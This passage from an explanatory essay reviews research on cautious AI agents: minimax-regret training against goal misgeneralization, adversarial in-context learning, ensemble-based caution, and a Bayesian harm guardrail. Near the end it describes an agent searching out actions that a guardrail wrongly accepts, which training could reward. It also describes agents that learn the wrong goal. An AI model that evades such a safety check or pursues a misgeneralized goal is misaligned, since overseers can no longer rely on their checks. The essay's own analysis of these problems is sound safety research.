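An adversary that chooses the training tasks can also correct a weakness of training for average reward that has little to do with attitudes to uncertainty. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one test, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese, so training may produce either behavior.

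Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is in the corner in all but one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training can only be relied on to get within 0.01 of the highest possible average, it may well produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the tasks that distinguish the two goals are rarer than the training's tolerance, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal.

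An adversary that maximises regret would show this mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, because its regret there is close to 1. Their second theorem shows that any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible reward after training, however the mix of mazes changes. This holds only for mazes that were available to the adversary.

It matters that the adversary maximises regret instead of minimising reward. An adversary that minimised reward could wall off the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from a maze in which every policy fails. Regret in that maze is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against an adversary that minimises expected reward can leave the wrong goal in place when some tasks offer little reward under any policy.

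This is a worst-case guarantee, but it involves little caution. In the main theorems the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be best in every maze at once. A policy that exactly maximised average reward would also go to the cheese everywhere, provided every maze had some chance of appearing. The adversary helps because real training stops short of the exact maximum. In the workshop, by contrast, the agent can't see whether the machine is faulty, and no policy is best in both cases. For tasks with such hidden facts, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified bound that allows for the regret no policy can avoid.

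Their experiments used three grid games and varied the share of revealing tasks from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the mouse game, training on a fixed task distribution succeeded only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of mazes. Every adversarial method they tried succeeded in that game at 1 per cent. The strongest adversary, which edited useful mazes to make similar ones and used the exact regret, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that they tested.

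Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score in a maze, so the practical substitute was the highest score any attempt had achieved there. In the third game, where the agent collects keys to open chests, high scores in the revealing tasks were so rare that this substitute gave misleading estimates of regret, and one adversarial method did worse than training on the fixed distribution. An adversary also can't repeat or edit a kind of task that never comes up, so when the training distribution contained no revealing mazes, success depended on whether edits could create one.

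### An adversary inside each task

When an adversary acts within each task, training still averages over tasks but uses the worst case in each. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses this design for networks that learn a new task from examples.

Each task has two classes of points, both normally distributed. The class averages lie opposite each other, and the classes have the same spread. A random rotation then turns the whole arrangement, so the network has to work out from *N* labelled examples which directions separate the classes in this task. The examples are accurate. Finally the network has to classify a new point, the query, which the adversary may move by a distance of up to ρ. Training on *T* tasks minimises

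$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(y_t\, f(x_t+\Delta;\,D_t)\big)$$

Here *D_t* is the set of examples in task *t*, *x_t* is the query, and *y_t* is its class, which is 1 or −1. The sign of *f* is the network's predicted class, and the loss ℓ falls as the network's confidence in the correct class rises. The uncertainty set is the ball of radius ρ around the query.

The best classifier adds up the query's features with suitable weights. If a feature has average μ_*i* in one class (and −μ_*i* in the other) and variance λ_*i*, its best weight is

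$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where τ is zero when there is no adversary and increases with ρ. Suppose there are two features, a large, noisy one with average 1 and variance 1, and a small, precise one with average 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an adversary the weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies equally on the two features. It errs on 8 per cent of unaltered queries. But an adversary that can move the query by 0.51 easily swamps a feature with an average of 0.1, and the error rises to 99 per cent. Against this adversary τ is 1 and the best weights are about 0.5 and 0.1. The classifier now relies mainly on the large feature and errs on 31 per cent of altered queries. On unaltered ones it errs on 15 per cent, nearly twice as many as before.

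Kumano proves that adversarial training finds such a classifier for tasks the network has never seen. With high probability, its error on altered queries exceeds the lowest error any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the task, by at most a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

Quadrupling the number of training tasks halves the first term, and doubling the number of examples in each task halves the second. A new random rotation almost never matches one from training, so the network can't succeed by memorising tasks.

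The theorem applies to transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention and at least *r* layers. Here *r*, the order of the data structure, is the number of different variances among the directions that help separate the classes. It also determines whether the adversary makes a difference. If *r* is 1, all the useful features are equally noisy, so adding τ shrinks their weights in the same proportion and the answers stay the same. If *r* is 2 or more, as in the example with two features, Kumano proves that standard training leaves the error on altered queries a constant amount above the lowest possible, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial training permanently loses some accuracy on unaltered queries.

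The network also needs more examples when an adversary can alter the query. In a problem with *d* features, where *d* is large, it needs only one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error if nobody alters the query, but against the adversary the number it needs grows in proportion to √*d*.

Kumano then used photographs to test six-layer transformers with ordinary attention. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart after seeing 50 examples of each, and neither kind had appeared in training. The adversary altered a compressed numerical summary of the query photograph, not its pixels.

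| Photograph collection | Training | Accuracy on unaltered queries | Accuracy on altered queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |

On Caltech-256 the trade looks favourable, since adversarial training lowers performance on ordinary queries by 3.4 percentage points and raises it on altered ones by 38.6. On Tiny ImageNet the loss on ordinary queries is 10.4 points, and the adversarially trained network is right only slightly more than half the time on altered ones.

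These results show that a network can carry caution into unfamiliar tasks, but not that it does so by taking a minimum, because a fixed pessimistic belief would produce the same classifier. Kumano's formula implies that the best weights against the adversary are also the ordinary best weights for a world in which the class averages are closer together. In the example with two features, the averages would be 0.5 and 0.001 instead of 1 and 0.1. An engineer could leave the labelled examples alone, shift every query in this way, and train on the plain average to get the same classifier in the limit of unlimited data.

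We can read the network's caution as a belief that queries are less trustworthy than examples. Additional accurate examples won't weaken this belief, because the examples before an altered query were always accurate in training. For the same reason, a long record at normal speed didn't remove the fear of a dormant fault.

### Loading the dice against the agent

Grau-Moya and colleagues put an adversary inside the task in a different way, by changing the odds of what happens after the agent acts. The agent learns an estimate *V* of how good each outcome is, and the training environment uses these estimates against it. If *T*(*o*|*a*) is the normal probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, the environment replaces it with

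$$\rho(o\mid a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. When β is negative, outcomes that the agent values highly become less likely. When β is positive they become more likely, and when β is zero the odds are normal. In practice the environment draws ten outcomes at the normal odds and picks one of them using the weights *e*^(β*V*).

Suppose an urn holds five green marbles worth 1 each and five red ones worth −1 each. With β at −1, the chance of drawing green falls from 50 to 12 per cent, so the agent learns to value the urn at −0.76. It will therefore prefer an urn full of white marbles worth 0 each, although the marbles in both urns average 0.

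Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that for small β the learned value is approximately the normal average plus β times the variance, which is the simple form of risk aversion described earlier. The approximation can be rough when an outcome is rare and severe. For the new machine with a recorded fault rate of one in twenty, deducting a hundredth of the variance gave a value of 0.97. Reweighting the odds with β at −0.01 raises the chance of an accident from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent and lowers the machine's value to 0.60, though the agent refuses the machine at either value.

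In Experiment 1, the agent saw the contents of two urns and chose once. In testing, one urn held only white marbles, which made its payoff certain, and the other held ten marbles in some mixture of white, green and red. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents for each value of β and tested them on all 66 mixtures. Agents trained with β at −1 chose the certain urn most of the time. Agents trained with higher values of β took more risks, especially when the mixture had a high variance. Those trained with β at zero were nearly but not exactly indifferent to risk, and Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that the remaining bias is a side effect of the training method.

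Experiment 2 hid the urns' contents and let the agent make 20 draws. Agents trained with β at zero or below always started with the certain urn, which is sensible because one draw reveals its contents. Their choices had stabilised by about the eighth draw, and those trained with β at −1 mostly stayed with the certain urn. These agents remained cautious after learning what was in the urns, as one would expect if they were averse to spread.

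In an appendix, Grau-Moya and colleagues derive the loading formula from the same kind of imagined opponent as in Hansen and Sargent's rule, with the same relative-entropy penalty. A β of −1 corresponds to a θ of 1. Hansen and Sargent's rule adds the penalty back when it values an option, so it values the urn with five green and five red marbles at −0.43. The trained agent experiences only the loaded draws and values the same urn at −0.76. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their agents learn something similar but not identical to the penalised value.

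Experiment 1 can be explained without a cautious rule. Once the agent's estimates have settled, the environment biases the draws in a fixed way, and ordinary training on urns with the same bias would teach the same values. Green was worth 1 and red −1 throughout these experiments, so the agents may have learned that red comes up more often than an urn's contents suggest. The swap test could separate the two explanations if the network took the value of each colour as an input. When red becomes the winning colour, an agent that expects too much red should strongly prefer the mixed urn, which it would now value at 0.76, while a risk-averse agent should still avoid it.

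### A policy for one set or a rule for any set

A programmed worst-case rule takes the uncertainty set as an input, so changing the set can change its choice. A network trained against one set learns only the answer for that set. Kumano's image experiments, for example, tested the network on new tasks but kept the same limit on alterations as in training, and the network never received that limit as an input.

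A network can make many more errors if the set of alterations available to the adversary changes after training. In the example with two features, a network trained against alterations of up to 0.1 would weight the precise feature about 1.6 times as heavily as the large one. If the adversary could then move the query by 0.51, this network would err on 42 per cent of queries, compared with the best possible figure of 31 per cent.

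Adversarial training can be counterproductive if the set of possible alterations changes shape. Suppose the adversary can still move the query by 0.51, but only by changing the large feature. The best response is to rely on the precise feature, which gives an error rate of 13 per cent. The network trained against alterations in every direction relies on the large feature, and its error rate is 31 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a network with standard training. An agent with a general worst-case rule would switch to the precise feature once it was told the new limits.

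Engineers who train robots face the same difficulty when they choose the set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) notes that a large fixed set can make a policy too conservative, while a small one can leave it taking risks. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) give the network a description of the set at the start of each episode. In one task, a robot has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes any size. The robot can't measure the peg without trying it, but it can learn the strength of its own movements after a few actions. The method narrows the set as the robot learns, and the policy stays cautious about whatever is still uncertain.

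Xie and colleagues replace the strict minimum with a softer score, the average over the worst fraction α of the set. If the workshop agent learns that the fault probability is between 1 and 15 per cent, the strict worst case values the new machine at 0.47. The average over the worst tenth of that range is 0.54, and the average over the whole range is 1.18. The agent refuses the machine under the first two scores and accepts it under the third. Training maximises the average of the softer score over many sets. Their method did better in the worst cases of new environments than earlier robust methods.

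This weakens the claim that training can never produce more than a prior. If engineers train a network on many described sets and score it by the strict worst case within each, the best-scoring network must apply the worst-case rule to every set in training, and no single prior could account for all its choices. But Xie and colleagues drew their sets from one family, each defined by a centre and a width. A network that handles a new width may have learned to interpolate between the widths it was trained on, rather than a rule that works on other kinds of set.

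To test whether the network has learned a general rule, a tester would keep its weights fixed and describe a new set to it only at test time, with no examples of what the adversary does. Ellsberg's urns offer a simple version of this test. The known urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the tester describes the limits on the contents of the unknown urn. Training should include neither these limits nor this way of describing them.

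| Black balls in the unknown urn | Winning colour | Worst-case rule | Single probability at the midpoint | Habit of avoiding unknown urns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 60 | Black | Known | Known | Known |
| 10 to 60 | Red | Known | Unknown | Known |
| 55 to 80 | Black | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| 55 to 80 | Red | Known | Known | Known |

The second row distinguishes the worst-case rule from using a single probability, and the third distinguishes it from a habit of refusing anything unfamiliar. A network's behaviour would be good evidence of a rule only if it got both rows right over many sets and varied payoffs. Neither Kumano nor Grau-Moya and colleagues ran such a test on their adversarially trained networks.

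## Teaching an agent to respond to its own ignorance

An agent that refuses everything unfamiliar would have avoided the workshop's dormant fault without following the worst-case rule. It would have refused to run the machine at full speed because nobody had done so before. Such an agent needs a signal that a situation is unfamiliar. An ordinary network doesn't provide one, because it returns a value for any input, even one unlike its training data. Engineers can use disagreement among several networks trained separately on the same data, called an ensemble, as the signal. The networks tend to agree where the data settle the answer and may differ elsewhere.

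Engineers must also decide what the agent does when the networks disagree. They can train another network to respond, or they can write the response as a fixed rule.

### Blue marbles, then yellow ones

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained this response in twenty networks, each with different random starting weights. They used the same urns of ten white, green and red marbles (worth 0, 1 and −1) as in their experiments on risk. The networks learned to choose between an urn of one colour and an urn with a random mixture. Their training did not determine the value of a colour they never saw.

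Disagreement within such an ensemble is different from ordinary risk. Networks that have seen many red and green marbles all value an urn with five of each at about 0, although the draw is a gamble. They may disagree about the value of an urn with ten marbles of a new colour, even if every marble of that colour is worth the same. The ensemble can therefore serve as an uncertainty set, with each network as a member. A programmer could apply the worst-case rule by valuing every urn at the lowest of the 20 estimates.

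Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained another network, the top-policy, to choose using only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's 20 estimates for each urn. They kept the ensemble fixed and trained the top-policy on urns that could also contain blue marbles, which were absent from the ensemble's training. Blue marbles were worth −1 for some agents and 0, 1 or 2 for others. In testing, they replaced the blue marbles with yellow ones, which were new to both the ensemble and the top-policy.

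In Experiment 3, the agent saw the contents of both urns and chose once. One urn held ten white marbles, and the other held one of the 66 possible mixtures of red, green and yellow. The researchers trained five agents from different random seeds for each value of blue. They showed each agent every mixture in 100 different orders, because the order of the marbles slightly affected the agents' choices. This gave 33,000 choices for each value of blue.

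The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles, while its mean still reflected whether the urn had more green or more red. As the number of yellow marbles rose, agents trained with bad blue marbles chose the white urn more often, while those trained with good blue marbles chose it less often.

In Experiment 4, the agents could not see the urns' contents and were allowed 20 draws. They always checked the urn of one colour first. Those trained with bad blue marbles then mostly stayed with it, while those trained with better blue marbles chose the urn with yellow marbles more often.

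Experiment 5 tested the method in a small grid world, where an agent moved around a room containing 20 marbles and could see two tiles in each direction. Over 200 random starting layouts, agents trained with blue marbles worth −1 collected fewer marbles of the new colour, grey, than agents trained with blue marbles worth 1. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding both red and grey made some green ones harder to reach.

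### Has the agent learned a rule or a prior?

These experiments show that a learned response to unfamiliar things can extend to colours that never appeared in training. They do not show that the agent considers the worst case. The top network learned by maximising average reward, so the earlier argument about average reward applies to it. Its best policy is to value an urn at the average payoff of the training urns that produced the same two numbers:

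$$Q(m,s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{payoff}\mid \text{ensemble mean}=m,\ \text{ensemble spread}=s\,]$$

Suppose an urn of ten blue marbles gives a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and no other training urn does. If blue marbles are worth −1, the top network learns to value those two numbers at −1. It will then also value an urn of ten yellow marbles at −1 if that urn gives the same numbers. If blue marbles had been worth 2, the network would value the yellow urn at 2. It doesn't need to take a minimum in either case.

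The agent may therefore have learned a prior that unfamiliar things are bad. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and they describe their agents as not Bayes-optimal. But it fits their account of how the agents learn, since they expect the top network to become cautious or bold depending on whether unfamiliar things gave low or high rewards in training. The blue marbles were also barely ambiguous for the top network, because their value stayed the same throughout its training.

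A similar experiment with a language model supports this reading. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on trivia and multiple-choice questions. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one scored −3. Declining to answer scored −3 in one version and 0 in another.

As the questions became less familiar, models that lost 3 points for declining guessed at random more often, while models that lost nothing declined more often. With four possible answers, a random guess scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. Each model therefore responded to unfamiliar questions in the way that had scored best on average for the unfamiliar questions in its training, and it needed no ensemble to learn this.

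In another test, Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained models on target answers instead of rewards. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave that answer did not depend on familiarity. All the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so the experiments don't show how the models would respond to a new kind of question.

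### Two tests that could decide

The swap test could show whether the marble agent has a prior about new colours. Suppose some rounds reverse the usual payoffs, so that red is worth 1 and green −1. An agent that expects yellow marbles to be worth −1 in ordinary rounds should avoid them there and seek them in reversed rounds. A worst-case agent that allows any value from −1 to 1 should avoid them in both kinds of round.

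The top network could pass this test without a worst-case rule. If blue marbles were always bad in its training, it may have learned that any urn the ensemble disagrees about has a low payoff. Its only inputs are the mean and the spread, so it would avoid yellow marbles in reversed rounds too.

Researchers could prevent this by including reversed rounds in the training of both the ensemble and the top network. Blue marbles would be worth −1 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest, and an urn that caused disagreement would be worth about 0 on average. A network that maximised average reward would accept yellow marbles for a small premium. If the top network still refused them in both kinds of round, a prior learned from average payoffs would not explain its choices.

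The other test is to let unfamiliar things sometimes pay well. Suppose new colours are worth 1 in a fraction *p* of training episodes and −1 in the rest. The agent has 20 draws and can choose between an urn of white marbles and an urn filled with one new colour. It can try the new colour once, then continue if the marble pays and return to white if it doesn't. The expected gain from this plan is

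$$20p-(1-p)=21p-1$$

This is positive if *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If new colours give a positive reward in 10 per cent of episodes, a network that has learned to maximise average reward should try a yellow marble once, even though the expected reward from that draw is negative. A worst-case agent that considers both values possible would not try one, because a yellow marble could lose it 1 and a white marble never does.

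The published experiments can't settle this, because each agent trained with only one value for blue marbles. An agent whose blue marbles were always bad had no training episode in which something unfamiliar gave a high reward. If a yellow marble gave a reward of 1 during a test, the agent's next choice would depend on how it generalised to a history that never occurred in training.

### A hand-written rule over learned beliefs

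With a hand-written rule, engineers do not need to infer what the agent learned to do with its uncertainty. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, trained an ensemble to estimate rewards but programmed the response to disagreement themselves. (Mohammedalamen and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.)

In the main task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of the actions each name a digit, earning 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh asks for help and always earns 0.25. After training only on digits, the agent is tested on photographs of clothing or on handwritten letters. No digit is a sensible answer to a photograph of a boot, but a single network that chose the action with the highest estimated reward asked for help on less than 2 per cent of clothing images.

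Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward of each action, using different starting weights and different orderings of the data. They then applied a rule called *k*-of-*N*:

1. Draw *N* networks from the ensemble.
2. Calculate how well the current policy would do if each network's estimates were correct.
3. Adjust the policy to do better under the *k* networks that give it the lowest scores.
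4. Repeat with a new draw.

If *k* equals *N*, the policy maximises the average estimate. If *k* is 1 and *N* is large, it approaches the worst-case rule. With *k* at 1 and *N* at 20, it roughly maximises the average estimate over the worst twentieth of the networks, a softened worst case like the one Xie and colleagues used. Engineers can make the agent more or less cautious by changing *k* and *N*, without retraining the networks.

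The agent learned from its rewards, without being told, that asking for help was safe. Asking earned the same reward for every training image, so the networks learned to predict 0.25 for it whatever the image. They disagreed about the value of calling a boot a 3 or a 7, so the rule favoured asking for help. The table shows how often the agent did so.

| Images | Single network | 1-of-20, one policy for all images | 1-of-20, each image considered alone |
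|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Almost never | Almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | About 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |

When the agent considered letters one at a time, most of the letters it did not ask for help with, such as *o* and *s*, look like digits.

The agent was much more cautious when it considered each image alone. For example, suppose one network estimates the value of guessing as 1 on image A and 0 on image B, and another network's estimates are reversed. Guessing on both images averages 0.5 under either network, which is more than the 0.25 for asking for help. But if the agent considers each image alone, the lower estimate is 0 both times, so it asks for help on both. As with rectangular sets, allowing a different worst case in each situation makes the agent more cautious.

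In a harder task, the agent could not ask for help. Naming digit *a* correctly earned *a* + 1, and naming it wrongly lost (*a* + 2)/9. An agent with no idea what the image shows has a 1 in 10 chance of being right and loses 0.1 on average whichever digit it names. But it risks 0.22 to gain 1 if it names 0, and 1.22 to gain 10 if it names 9. On images of clothing, agents using more cautious settings of the rule chose lower digits.

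Mohammedalamen and colleagues then let the agents ask for help. Asking earned 0.05 when a signal in the image showed that help was available and lost 1.22 otherwise. On clothing images, the cautious agents asked far more often than the other agents when help was available. When help was unavailable, they never asked and named low digits instead.

They also tested the rule on a simple driving task. The car earned one point for each space it moved forward and lost points for entering a ditch or hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, so the data did not show whether hitting one on the road was bad. When obstacles appeared on the road, the average-reward policy almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

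The cautious policies worked because some networks predicted that collisions on the road would be as bad as collisions in the ditch. If 1 per cent of the networks had predicted this, a draw of 20 would have contained at least one of them only 18 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent had, it would have contained at least one 88 per cent of the time. Cohen and Hutter's theorem can use hypotheses with a ten-millionth of the truth's weight, but an ensemble of 2,000 networks cannot represent weights that small.

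The ensemble also needs enough data to learn which actions are safe. In a version of the help task with noisy rewards, when the networks were trained on only 1 per cent of the digit images, making the rule more cautious no longer led to more requests for help. The networks had not seen enough examples to infer that asking for help gave a consistent reward. With 10 per cent of the images, the agent was cautious again, even more so than with the full set.

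This design separates the two kinds of caution more clearly than the marble experiments do. The rule would pass the swap test if the networks' values for an unfamiliar urn ranged from −1 to 1, because reversing the payoffs would leave the lowest value at −1. But the implementation works only for small problems where the effects of the agent's actions are known and only their rewards are uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues intend it to supplement human safety planning.

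### A separate check on harm

A designer can also put a cautious rule in a separate program that can veto the agent's actions, leaving the agent's own decision rule unchanged. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail of this kind. For each action the agent proposes, the guardrail searches a set of plausible theories about the world for the one that gives the highest probability of harm, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

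The guardrail orders the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the workshop's posterior is 90 per cent on "sound", 8 per cent on "faulty" and 2 per cent on "dormant fault", and the agent proposes full speed. The chance of an accident is 0 under "sound", 10 per cent under "faulty" and 100 per cent under "dormant fault".

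| How the guardrail estimates harm | Estimated chance of an accident | Decision with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 2.8% | Allow |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.05 | 10% | Reject |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.01 | 100% | Reject |

Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same inequality that Cohen and Hutter used. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. While it is there, the highest estimate of the probability of harm from any theory in the set is at least the true probability. As before, the guarantee does not apply if the prior assigns the true theory zero probability.

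The researchers tested the idea on a slot machine with ten arms. The agent knew ten features of each arm but had to learn which features increased the payout, so it had 1,024 possible theories. The machine exploded if a single payout was too high, which put reward in conflict with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each version of the guardrail.

With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little and rarely caused an explosion. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is a weak result for the worst-case approach, since the theorem needs a very low α. With equal prior weights and δ at 5 per cent, α must be below 0.00005.

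The threshold also applies to each action separately, so small risks add up. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the threshold was 10 per cent. If each of 25 pulls carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion during the episode is about 93 per cent.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues still list six open problems, including how to limit excessive caution, estimate the posterior efficiently, and turn a plain-language description of harm into something a program can assign a probability to. The work therefore provides a theorem and a small simulation, not a guardrail that engineers could attach to a current language model.

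A more recent proposal, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), gives an agent a rule for deciding when to act without a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which may lose any amount. The algorithm chooses a trusted region of inputs. It abstains outside that region and acts inside it unless the evidence already shows that doing so would be harmful. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero if inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution and similar inputs have similar rewards. The similarity assumption would not hold for the dormant fault, where a small increase in speed causes a large loss.

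### When the warning does not come

An ensemble gives no warning if all its networks make the same mistake. This can easily happen, because they usually share a design and training data. If every network in the driving ensemble had predicted that collisions matter only in ditches, the agent would have driven at full speed even under the strictest worst-case rule.

Another reason for concern comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, in which Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards the best constant answer, which is the single answer that would minimise average training loss if given for every input. They found that unfamiliar inputs often produce weaker signals inside a network, so its fixed internal constants have more influence on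 the output.

This tendency can make a single network cautious if the constant answer is a cautious one. In one of their tasks, a network identified images and earned 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class without looking at the image averages

$$0.1\times 1-0.9\times 4=-3.5$$

A network trained to predict these rewards therefore abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier, whose training never included abstaining as a correct answer, almost never abstained.

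The same tendency could make disagreement within an ensemble a poor sign of unfamiliar input. If 20 networks trained on the same data all move towards the same constant, they will agree more as the input becomes stranger. Grau-Moya and colleagues saw disagreement rise with the number of yellow marbles, but a short list of marble colours is a much simpler input than a photograph, so their result may not hold for images.

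A designer also cannot rely on networks to move far enough towards the constant. In the digit task, the best constant estimates are about 0.1 for each digit and 0.25 for help. A network that reverted completely to these values would always ask for help with clothing, but the single network did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Kang, Setlur and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered by an adversary, and say they do not fully understand when the pattern holds.

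Another weakness of a trained response is that the top network may learn to ignore the ensemble. If it could see the marbles directly, it could learn that blue is bad without learning anything about disagreement, which would not help it with yellow. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore gave it only the ensemble's mean and spread in the urn experiments. In the grid world, however, it received all 20 networks' values separately, and their pattern might identify blue marbles. It also avoided grey marbles, which suggests that it had learned something more general. But Grau-Moya and colleagues report that it treated an unusual mean as a sign of unfamiliarity too, so disagreement was not its only cue.

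An agent may also find actions that a separate guardrail wrongly accepts. Suppose a guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000. It will almost certainly block a single harmful action, but an agent that searches through 10,000 can expect to find ten that pass. Bengio and colleagues include such loopholes among their open problems. The risk is greatest if training rewards the agent for getting actions accepted, since the agent then practices finding the guardrail's errors.

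Finally, a situation that looks familiar can have a new result. When metal fatigue sets in, for example, the new machine's next use may look just like the earlier ones. Networks that receive only the machine's speed and appearance would all predict that it is safe. The designer could add the number of past uses as an input, but would first have to suspect that it mattered.
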